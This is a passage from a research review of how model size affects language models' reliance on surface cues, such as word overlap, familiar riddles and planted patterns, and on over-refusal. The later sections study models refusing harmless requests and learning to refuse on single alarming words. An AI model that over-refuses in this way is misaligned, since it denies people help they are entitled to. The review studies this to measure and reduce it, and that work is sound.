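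| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 | 7.06 to 3.90 |
| Unrelated fact | "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091 | +0.078 | 3.02 to 4.61 |
| Random word | "Telescope." | +0.217 | +0.156 | 0.82 to 1.97 |

In the Cerebras-GPT fits, a model with ten times the parameters shifts less than half as much towards a false answer (10^−0.330 ≈ 0.47) but about 1.6 times as much towards a random word. The larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, but the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount, so the agreement between the families suggests that size matters on its own.

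A random word in the prompt reduced the correct answer's average lead over that word more in the largest Cerebras-GPT model than in the smallest. Kukreja and colleagues describe the larger models as worse at ignoring irrelevant words, but the largest model still favoured the correct answer more strongly. Its lead after the random word was 8.24, where it would otherwise have been 10.42, compared with 5.54 in the smallest model. The largest model was therefore less likely to prefer a random word such as "Telescope" to a correct answer such as "Berlin". With false statements, the smallest model favoured the false answer by 5.53 on average, while the largest favoured the correct one by 1.03.

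Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of why larger models might react more to stray material. They analyse a one-layer network that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and measure its size by the rank *r* of one of its weight matrices. The best network of rank *r* uses only the *r* input features that vary most. It gives each of these features a weight proportional to *N* / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ + Σλ), where *N* is the number of examples in each training prompt, λᵢ is the variance of feature *i*, and Σλ is the sum of all the variances. A larger network can therefore react to noise in minor features that a smaller one ignores. This fits the random-word result, but the theory leaves out factual knowledge, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which probably helps larger models resist false statements.

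Newer models show a similar split. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. As models grew, false context influenced their responses less, but a separate measure of distraction rose. The paper also concludes that smaller models rely more on repeating individual tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the random-word result.

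### Newer experiments with planted cues

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) repeats the size comparison most closely, but with text length as the cue. Its prompts contained 16 examples in which one label always went with long texts and the other with short ones. OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters all picked up the cue to some degree, but reliance did not consistently rise or fall with size. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a smaller model, the effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more. Tang and colleagues had found that performance drops shrank as prompts got longer, so the effect of adding examples seems to depend on the cue.

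More recent work uses planted cues mainly to test training methods or to check whether a model's output mentions following a hint. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), for instance, uses the black-square prompt as one of six kinds of misleading cue. Such experiments can show that current models still follow planted cues, but they don't compare models across a range of sizes.

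Scoring can also distort the results. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models often listed answers to all the example questions before answering the test question, so a program that read only the first line recorded the wrong answer. For Llama with the black-square cue, the measured rate was 6.5% if these lists counted as no answer and 53.9% if the researchers dropped the lists that never reached the test question. A weaker model that misunderstands the format more often could look much more or much less resistant to the cue than it is, depending on that choice.

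Examples in a prompt can also steer models away from a misleading feature. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict grades from data that included misleading features. Without examples, several models, including all the Claude models tested, made worse predictions when they reasoned longer. With a few solved examples, every model predicted more accurately, however long it reasoned.

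## Tests of large trained models on misleading wording

Researchers can also test a finished chat model on text whose wording suggests the wrong answer, without fine-tuning the model or planting a cue in its prompt. These tests are closer to ordinary use than the experiments described so far, but researchers have less control because most companies don't publish their training data. The tests also tend to mix three questions whose answers can differ for the same model: whether larger models get more of the misleading cases right, whether the gap between helpful and misleading cases closes, and whether a model's internal representations still encode the cue.

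### Six shortcuts in older chat models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024) tested eight chat models that are now old, including GPT-4 and three sizes of LLaMA 2, on six kinds of shortcut in language inference. Three are the HANS shortcuts. For the other three, they changed MNLI pairs in ways meant to preserve the right answer. They added a true statement containing a negation ("and green is not red") to the hypothesis, padded sentences with phrases like "red is red", or rewrote the premise in biblical English. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (*Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, 2024) likewise reported that the chat models of the time still used shortcuts.

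Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent on HANS pairs in which the two sentences share their words but the first does not entail the second. Some prompts included three solved MNLI pairs, and some asked the model to reason step by step.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | No examples, steps | Three examples, steps |
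|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 40.0 | 75.3 | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 42.2 | 48.5 | 74.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 40.7 | 3.6 | 69.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

LLaMA 2's results with solved examples and no reasoning fit the claim well. The 70B model labelled every entailment pair correctly and nearly all non-entailment pairs wrongly, so it called almost every high-overlap pair "entailment". It didn't give that answer to all text, since it scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where always giving the same answer would have scored 33.3%. The 7B model avoided the shortcut, but it is a poor comparison because it scored only 40.2% on the ordinary pairs.

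The table's results for prompts without solved examples contradict the claim. The 70B model did slightly better than the 7B model on these pairs, and 7 and 10 points better on the misleading halves of the other two HANS parts. The 13B model did far worse than both on those halves (6.0% and 0.8%), so the apparent trend comes from that one model.

GPT-4 got at least 99% of the misleading shared-word cases right with every prompt. It differs from LLaMA 2 in more than size, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more capable models use shortcuts more. In the other two HANS parts, however, GPT-4 got only 73.5% and 80.0% of the misleading cases right without examples in the prompt, compared with about 96% of the helpful ones.

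Results for the newer LLaMA 3 give the claim some support. Accuracy without examples rose from 89.2% with the 8B model to 96.8% with the 70B model on misleading shared-word cases. But accuracy fell from 48.3% to 39.9% where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 40.1% to 11.1% where it was a complete clause.

The choice of solved examples in the prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 83.8% of the misleading shared-word cases right with no examples, 38.7% with three MNLI pairs, and 90.3% with examples from the challenge set. The sharp drop in LLaMA 2 70B's accuracy may therefore depend partly on which three pairs its prompt included.

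Adding an irrelevant negation to MNLI pairs cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, but adding padding with no negation also lowered it, to 67.4%. Some of the loss probably comes from the oddness of the added text rather than from a link between negation and contradiction.

### Higher accuracy without a smaller gap

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tried to remove the help that models get from familiar words. Their main test is CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Caliper replaces each variable name, such as "smoking" or "cancer", with a placeholder such as X₁ or X₂. The numbers and the remaining words stay the same, so a model that works from the numbers should be just as accurate as before.

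Two other tests, CRASS and e-CARE, cover imagined alternatives and everyday causes and effects. They don't list their variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in the question and the answer options.

The table compares average results for models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and for nine models with 70 billion to about a trillion. The CLadder results cover only its questions about the effect of an action. The last column shows how much of each group's accuracy above random guessing was lost when the words were removed.

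| Test (guessing) | Smaller models, original → replaced | Larger models, original → replaced | Share lost, smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder (50%) | 61.8 → 54.2 | 64.2 → 57.5 | 64% / 47% |
| CRASS (25%) | 74.8 → 47.8 | 91.6 → 62.0 | 54% / 44% |
| e-CARE (50%) | 68.3 → 57.2 | 81.1 → 63.0 | 61% / 58% |

The larger models were more accurate on the replaced questions in all three tests. The percentage-point gap in accuracy between the original and replaced questions barely changed on CLadder, but it grew on the other two tests because accuracy rose faster on the original questions. The larger models lost a somewhat smaller share of the accuracy they could have lost.

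Results for individual models are also mixed. On CLadder, the gap was 8.6 points for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters and 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase from 14 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on replaced questions by 7 or 8 points in every test. With the same increase, the gap fell from 8.6 to 5.2 points on CLadder but rose from 20.9 to 33.6 on CRASS and from 13.8 to 19.6 on e-CARE. Each model answered 500 CLadder questions, which gives a single accuracy score a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between models mean little.

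The lost accuracy may not have come from shortcuts, because the nouns in CRASS and e-CARE carry much of the meaning. A reader can't tell what probably happened after "the X₁ hit the X₂" without knowing whether X₁ was a feather or a truck. Yu and Zhou didn't test people on the questions with the nouns replaced, so there is no measure of how many remain answerable.

CLadder is better suited to the method, but replacing words with placeholders sometimes breaks its questions. In the coffee example, "drinking" becomes X₂ in the final question, while "drink" stays unchanged in the sentences that give the probabilities. In another printed example, the original question is about the chance of freckles, but the replaced version is about the placeholder for the treatment. Yu and Zhou describe such artefacts as mild and argue that they can't explain why the gap is large in stories about vaccines (21.3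 points) and absent in stories about water.

The gap disappears on CLadder questions that use made-up words from the start, but the models scored near chance on those questions and so had little accuracy to lose. The differences between story topics are better evidence that models use what they learned in training about familiar causes, which would often help them outside a test.

The pattern of a sentence can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own template. For example, facts about countries might always use one template and facts about genres another. They then tested the models on facts written in another type's template.

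| Parameters | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 |

Increasing model size didn't reduce the drop in accuracy. Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern hardly changed accuracy, which stayed between 90% and 93%. But the larger models were better at paraphrases that broke the pattern, improving from 53% to 84% within the same type of fact.

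As in the experiments that removed counterexamples from MNLI, the fine-tuning data contained nothing that would train these models to ignore the cue. The sentences were also deliberately vague about how one thing was associated with another. A sentence about Paris, for example, didn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a continent, so the pattern provided some legitimate information about which fact to give.

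Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using tweets labelled by sentiment. They called a template "in-domain" if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording, and "cross-domain" if it had not. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with in-domain templates and 36% with cross-domain ones, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. Under this definition, a model that is merely inconsistent across phrasings would show a drop. Several scores are also multiples of one sixth or one eighth, which suggests that there were very few test items.

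### Using a cue without needing it

Current models can still get a lot out of surface words when the meaning is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from inference questions and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance survived:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance).

OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 89.3% on ordinary MNLI pairs and about 72% without nouns, so it kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy (*R* = 70). On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, its *R* was 19. Across seven models that answered directly, *R* ranged from 36 to 70 on MNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI.

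Model size made little difference to how much OLMo 3 depended on the deleted words. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data as the larger model, had an *R* of 68 on MNLI and 14 on ANLI. The larger model was, however, 10 points more accurate on ordinary ANLI questions.

The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style questions than on the cue-avoiding questions. When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models given this test kept more of their accuracy on the cue-avoiding questions, because this removed function words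 such as "not" and "never", which had carried many of the cues.

With the full text, however, the models got 93 to 98% of the questions without known cues right. They could evidently draw the inference without those cues, though they could also exploit the cues when given little else. Unlike the questions in HANS, these don't force a model to choose between the cue and the meaning. The new questions were also easy, and usually only one volunteer had labelled each, so small differences between models are unreliable.

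### Familiar-looking questions in models from 2026

Other recent tests do make the usual answer wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, and the answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the horse's name is no longer needed to explain the dates. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

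*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of practical questions built around a hidden constraint. The best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Walking is fine if the person only wants to buy a gift card there. The paper includes 100 pairs in which a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", reverses the answer that people prefer.

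The next table gives accuracy in percent on both tests for three models that took both.

| | Real riddle | Altered riddle | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 100 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 99 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 92 | 69 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | 96 | 90 |

Accuracy on the altered riddles doesn't simply rise with capability. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than Opus 4.6, got 57.4% of them right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (47.0%). Models did worse on an altered riddle if they could recite more of the original from memory. Yet Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the originals almost word for word, so knowing a riddle doesn't force a model to give the riddle's usual answer. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning,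 but they describe switching it off only for Qwen. Different default reasoning settings might explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead.

Li and colleagues score a model by how often it picks the careful option when the constraint applies, minus how often it does so when the constraint is absent. GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always picks the careful option scores zero, even though it is right whenever the constraint applies. The ten models scored from 0.41 (Llama 4 Scout) to 0.88 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), and people scored 0.87. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Over-refusal is a similar error, in which a model is cautious in a situation that only resembles one that calls for caution.

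In a further experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". They repeated this for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking changed with distance in almost the same way for both destinations, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car therefore reduced the preference for walking, but the distance cue still affected the answer when it should have been irrelevant.

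Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and the strength of that error did not change steadily with model size. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving, mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, so the constraint's average shift of −2.5 was enough to switch its choice to driving. A model can therefore answer a misleading question correctly because it responds weakly to the cue in general, without treating the meaning as decisive. On similar puzzles about physical constraints, *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40%.

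### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Reasoning in steps often reduces reliance on a cue, but the benefit depends on the model. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with three solved examples, it raised LLaMA 2 70B's accuracy on the misleading shared-word cases from 3.6% to 66.2%. Accuracy on the helpful cases fell from 100% to 78.2%, but the average still rose from 51.8% to 72.2%. The model therefore got better at telling the two kinds of pair apart and didn't just answer "entailment" less often. The same change of prompt lowered the 7B model's score from 75.3% to 34.9%. With reasoning, the largest LLaMA 2 model did best and the smallest did worst, the opposite of the order without it.

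Even GPT-4 did not always benefit from reasoning. Without solved examples, it raised the model's accuracy on misleading clauses from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered its accuracy on misleading unbroken stretches of words from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Yu and Zhou found that prompts can also shrink the gap by making a model less accurate. They asked five models with up to 14 billion parameters to fill in a structured series of reasoning steps before answering CLadder questions. The average gap fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but accuracy fell on both the original questions (from 62.6% to 57.2%) and the replaced ones (from 55.6% to 53.4%).

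Models trained to reason seem to do better than models that are only prompted to do so. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had gaps of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, compared with averages of 6.7, 29.6 and 18.1 for the nine large models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, had gaps of 10.2, 32.1 and 16.5. R1 gave no usable answer about 20% of the time, so the exact size of its gaps is uncertain, but all three were positive whether or not those failures counted as errors.

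*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, using models trained to solve search problems on graphs. Changing how many links pointed to each candidate answer strongly affected models that answered directly but barely affected those that wrote out their steps. The cue was the number of links rather than a word, but the result supports the idea that working through a problem can replace guessing from a surface feature.

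Reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. R1 had the second-highest score on Li and colleagues' paired questions, but it got only 57.8% right on a separate set of questions like the car-wash one, in which some object has to be at the destination. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, the reasoning model Grok 4.7 kept about as much accuracy without nouns on MNLI as on ANLI (43% and 38%), unlike the models that answered directly. But like those models, it kept more accuracy on the new questions where the writers had imitated MNLI's style.

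### Word overlap in internal representations

A model may answer correctly even though its internal representations group sentences by shared words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. For example, "The red cup is left of the plate" has the paraphrase "The plate is to the right of the red cup" and the distractor "The red plate is left of the cup".

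At each layer of a model, the researchers turned every sentence into one vector, by averaging the vectors for its tokens or by taking the last one. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and measured the distance *d* between them. A layer passes the test if

*d*(original, paraphrase) < min{*d*(original, distractor), *d*(paraphrase, distractor)}.

If the three distances were in random order, it would pass a third of the time.

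Rizwan and colleagues found that word overlap caused failures at every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, including the versions trained to follow instructions. The later layers did better than the middle ones. Instruction training made almost no difference in the first half of the network. It improved the later layers more, but many failures remained when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation between objects. Even models trained to represent similarity of meaning had trouble with these distractors, although they were nearly perfect when the distractor only swapped a name. The study mainly compared kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether the effect of word overlap shrinks with scale.

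They also trained simple classifiers to identify each token from its vector. The classifiers did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better again later. Overlap also distorted the results of the distance test most in the middle layers. So overlap can still distort the similarity between two sentences in layers where the individual words are harder to identify.

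Despite these results, the models might answer questions about the sentences correctly. A model has to represent words to quote or translate a text, and it can represent a cue clearly without basing its answers on it. The distance test also weights every part of the vector equally, while the model's later layers may use only the parts that matter for an answer.

The distortion does affect tools that depend on such representations. BERTScore, which grades summaries by comparing their representations with those of a reference text, scored a word-sharing distractor at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. Rizwan and colleagues also edited single facts in a model's weights and checked its answers to unrelated questions. The edit changed the top answer for 56.6% of questions worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of questions worded differently. Shared wording therefore made side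 effects more common but accounted for only a small part of them.

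## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments with planted cues and with refusals

Released chat models differ in their training data as well as their size. To isolate the effect of size on refusals, researchers can train open models of several sizes on the same examples. Hardly any studies have done this to test the effect of size, but several studies of training methods report results for more than one size.

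### A planted habit of not answering

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 chat models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a chosen answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of good and bad answers to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is similar but uses single answers marked good or bad.

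Shuieh and colleagues built nine training sets, each with an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, the good answers always contained a date. The tasks were school arithmetic, questions about a passage of text, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length.

Most of the patterns did little harm to accuracy. When the share of good answers to passage questions that contained a planted word such as "was" rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning changed by about 2 points at most, at every model size. This is weak evidence that the models resisted the cue, because the cue was in the answers rather than the questions, and a model that has learned to put "was" in every answer can still answer correctly.

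In one pattern that was harmful to follow, the planted good answers were all "no answer", which resembles a learned refusal. The table gives accuracy in percent when 10% and then 90% of the examples were of this kind.

| Parameters | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 44.2 → 12.2 | 26.7 → 26.9 | 28.2 → 21.9 |
| 8 billion | 48.2 → 13.3 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 29.7 → 6.9 |
| 70 billion | 47.2 → 7.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 | 34.1 → 31.2 |

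After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model lost the most accuracy (40 points, against 32 for the smallest). The paper describes no feature of the questions that correlated with "no answer", so this result shows how thoroughly a model adopts a common response, not how much it relies on a cue. Larger models may imitate their training data more closely.

With DPO and KTO, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 3 points or less and the 8-billion-parameter model lost the most. These methods may look safer than supervised fine-tuning partly because they changed the models less. The supervised runs went through the data three times instead of once, with a learning rate four to seven times higher. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. That seems right, since they trained only one model for each combination of size, method,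 training set and percentage, 162 in total.

### Reinforcement learning also favours features that are easy to extract

Lovering and colleagues had found that extractability predicts what a model learns in supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also predicts what a model learns from rewards for its own responses.

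The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 model to continue film reviews. They rewarded it for positive text if the prompt contained a target feature, and for negative text otherwise. A cue usually appeared with the target. Counterexamples were prompts that contained the cue but not the target, so the correct continuation was negative.

The table shows four of the tasks. Relative extractability is the ratio of description lengths that Lovering and colleagues used, and a higher value means the target is easier to extract. The last column gives the share of counterexamples needed before the model got a high reward on prompts containing only the cue.

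| Target | Cue | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| A high score out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order matches the theory, but the 50% figure overstates what the model learned. With that many counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts contained the target, and the model apparently learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This earned the model a high reward on prompts with only the cue, but its reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. A chat model that stopped over-refusing by answering everything would show the same pattern.

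Counterexamples also didn't reliably teach the model the target, though it could still learn that the cue was unreliable. Training never included prompts with the target but no cue, and on those prompts more counterexamples clearly helped only in the task with scores out of ten.

Results were similar with GPT-2 large, but Cruz and colleagues measured extractability only in the smaller model, so the experiment can't show whether the target is easier to extract from a larger model. They also planted only one cue at a time and left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy on prompts with neither feature.

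### The same training data for base models of five sizes

The training experiment in *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how model size affects over-refusal. The researchers also ranked 29 released chat models. They created about 16,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, using one language model to write the requests and another to judge whether they were unsafe. Each request had to make at least one of four chat models refuse. People then checked the roughly 1,100 requests in the test set.

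Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 examples from either Tulu-3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers, or OpenThoughts, a set of problems with long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. OpenThoughts has no safety examples. They then tested the models on the harmless FalseReject requests and on the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench. They counted a harmless request as answered if the model gave full help or safe partial help, and a harmful request as handled safely if the model refused or gave only safe partial help.

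The paper doesn't analyse this experiment by size, so the comparison here is drawn from its table of results. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Tulu-3: harmless answered | Tulu-3: AdvBench safe | Reasoning data: harmless answered | Reasoning data: AdvBench safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 70.1 | 99.2 | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 65.5 | 100 | 96.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 66.4 | 99.2 | 88.0 | 43.3 |
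| Llama 3, 8B | 57.4 | 100 | 97.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 69.6 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 29.2 |

(The paper also reports results on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests. They are left out here because the Tulu-3 figures for the smallest Qwen and Llama models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

After training on Tulu-3, the larger model in each family refused harmless requests more often than the smaller one, by about 5 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for Llama. With 1,100 test requests, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the Llama difference is too large to come from the choice of requests, and the Qwen difference probably is too. If larger models were simply better at identifying intent, one would expect them to refuse fewer harmless requests.

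The larger models were also more cautious with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, safe handling rose from 92.0% to 99.4% for Qwen and from 94.9% to 99.4% for Llama. Every model scored at least 99% on AdvBench, another such set, which left little room for a difference. The larger models seem to have learned to refuse more readily in general, so the result doesn't show that they are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

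The reasoning data had the opposite effect. The larger models answered nearly every harmless request but also answered most of the harmful ones. They had mostly not learned to refuse at all, so their low over-refusal rate is not evidence that size helped.

The smallest Qwen model failed to answer 29% of the harmless requests after training on data that never taught it to refuse, but some of these failures may be muddled responses rather than refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that measures of harmfulness and compliance agreed less in smaller Llama models, and suggests that less coherent responses may affect the automatic judges. If so, part of the apparent improvement with size comes from larger models writing clearer answers.

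### What happens when counterexamples are added

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with 1,300 added FalseReject examples, which are counterexamples of a kind that ordinary safety data may lack. The next table shows the over-refusal rate after Tulu-3 training and the share of AdvBench requests handled safely after reasoning training, first without and then with the added examples.

| Base model | Tulu-3: over-refusal (%) | Reasoning data: AdvBench safe (%) |
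|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 29.9 → 4.4 | 66.9 → 97.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 34.5 → 0.8 | 32.3 → 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 33.6 → 2.9 | 43.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 42.6 → 1.2 | 17.1 → 100 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 30.4 → 1.4 | 29.2 → 100 |

The larger Qwen and Llama models over-refused more than the smaller ones without the added examples, but less with them. This is consistent with larger models learning more from counterexamples but gaining little when the data contain few. Among the models trained on reasoning data, over-refusal fell below 0.5% at every size.

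This result is encouraging, but the scoring overstates it. The added responses all describe safe and unsafe readings of the request, help with the safe one, and warn about the other. Such a response counts as an answer to a harmless request and as safe handling of a harmful one, so a model that responded this way to everything could score 100% on both tests without telling the two kinds of request apart.

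The training and test requests also came from the same process, so a larger model may do better because it learns the dataset's style more completely. Every model ended within a few points of a perfect score, so the remaining differences between sizes are small.

### The same refusals from 2 to 72 billion parameters

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, covered a much wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Each safe response came in three versions: only an apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request"; only an explanation of what was wrong with the request; and the apology followed by the explanation, as in most of the original safety data.

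The table gives over-refusal rates in percent, calculated from the compliance rates in the paper. They combine the 250 safe prompts in XSTest with 300 from OKTest, a similar set.

| Base model | Apology only | Apology and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 58 | 51 | 31 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 46 | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 60 | 52 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 58 | 53 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 43 | 51 | 24 |
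| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 60 | 48 | 29 |

Larger models did not reliably over-refuse less when the safety data contained apologies. When the refusals in that data used the usual combination of apology and explanation, Qwen's over-refusal rate stayed between 51% and 53% as its size increased 24-fold. Llama's rate fell by 12 points with size, and Gemma's hardly changed. With apologies alone, the rate fell with size for Gemma and Qwen but rose for Llama.

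With explanations alone, the largest Qwen and Llama models had the lowest over-refusal in their families, by 5 to 7 points. They didn't achieve this by answering more harmful requests, since harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct fell from 6% to 2% between the smaller and larger Llama models and from 7% to 3% between the smallest and largest Qwen models. The improvements in over-refusal are small, and sampling error alone could account for a difference of about 6 points. Removing the apologies from the responses had a much larger effect than model size, lowering over-refusal by 19 to 27 points in every model.

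These rates are high partly because Kim and Kim used a strict judge, which counts any response with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model then answers the question. Llama 8B trained on explanations answered 71% of the XSTest prompts according to this judge and 81% according to a more lenient one. The strict judge's labels matched those of human raters more closely, but the rates can't be compared directly with those from FalseReject, which counts safe partial help as an answer.

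### How an apology becomes attached to a word

Kim and Kim also tested whether models were responding to alarming words, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they trained a model on the same 256 harmful requests but added apologies only to the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that word. The other responses had only explanations. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

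Attaching apologies to "shoot" made Llama 8B refuse 28% of harmless requests containing that word, such as one about taking photographs. It refused 10 to 12% of these requests when the apologies were attached to one of the other four words instead. Averaged over the five words, Llama 8B refused harmless requests containing a word 11 percentage points more often when the apologies were attached to that word than when they were attached to a different one. In the three other model families tested, the increase was 8 to 15 points.

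This is the most direct evidence here that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to over-refuse in response to a single word. But the apologies also had effects beyond the chosen word. Llama's refusals of harmless requests about money rose from 40% to 58% even when the apologies were attached to a different word. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones form weaker associations.

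The apology's meaning may matter less than its use as a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama 8B's over-refusal rate rose from 35% to 55%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 different apologies gave a rate of 45%, compared with 60% for the original wording. A plausible reason is that the model can easily decide whether to use a fixed opening from the words in the request, before it has written anything about what the request means. An explanation has to vary with the request, so predicting it takes more than spotting an alarming word.

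The difference between apologies and explanations isn't due to their length. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, making it about as long as an apology, over-refusal was 31%. Adding more safety data of the same kind didn't help. Increasing it from 256 to 2,048 examples raised Llama 8B's over-refusal from 54% to 82% when the examples contained only apologies, and barely changed it when they contained only explanations (35% and 34%).

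Putting the reasoning first can also help a much larger model. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were harmful requests with refusals. After this training, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters refused 36% of XSTest's safe prompts. When each refusal in the training data followed an explanation written by GPT-4, the model refused only 4%, and it still answered none of the unsafe prompts.

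### Adding safety training to finished chat models

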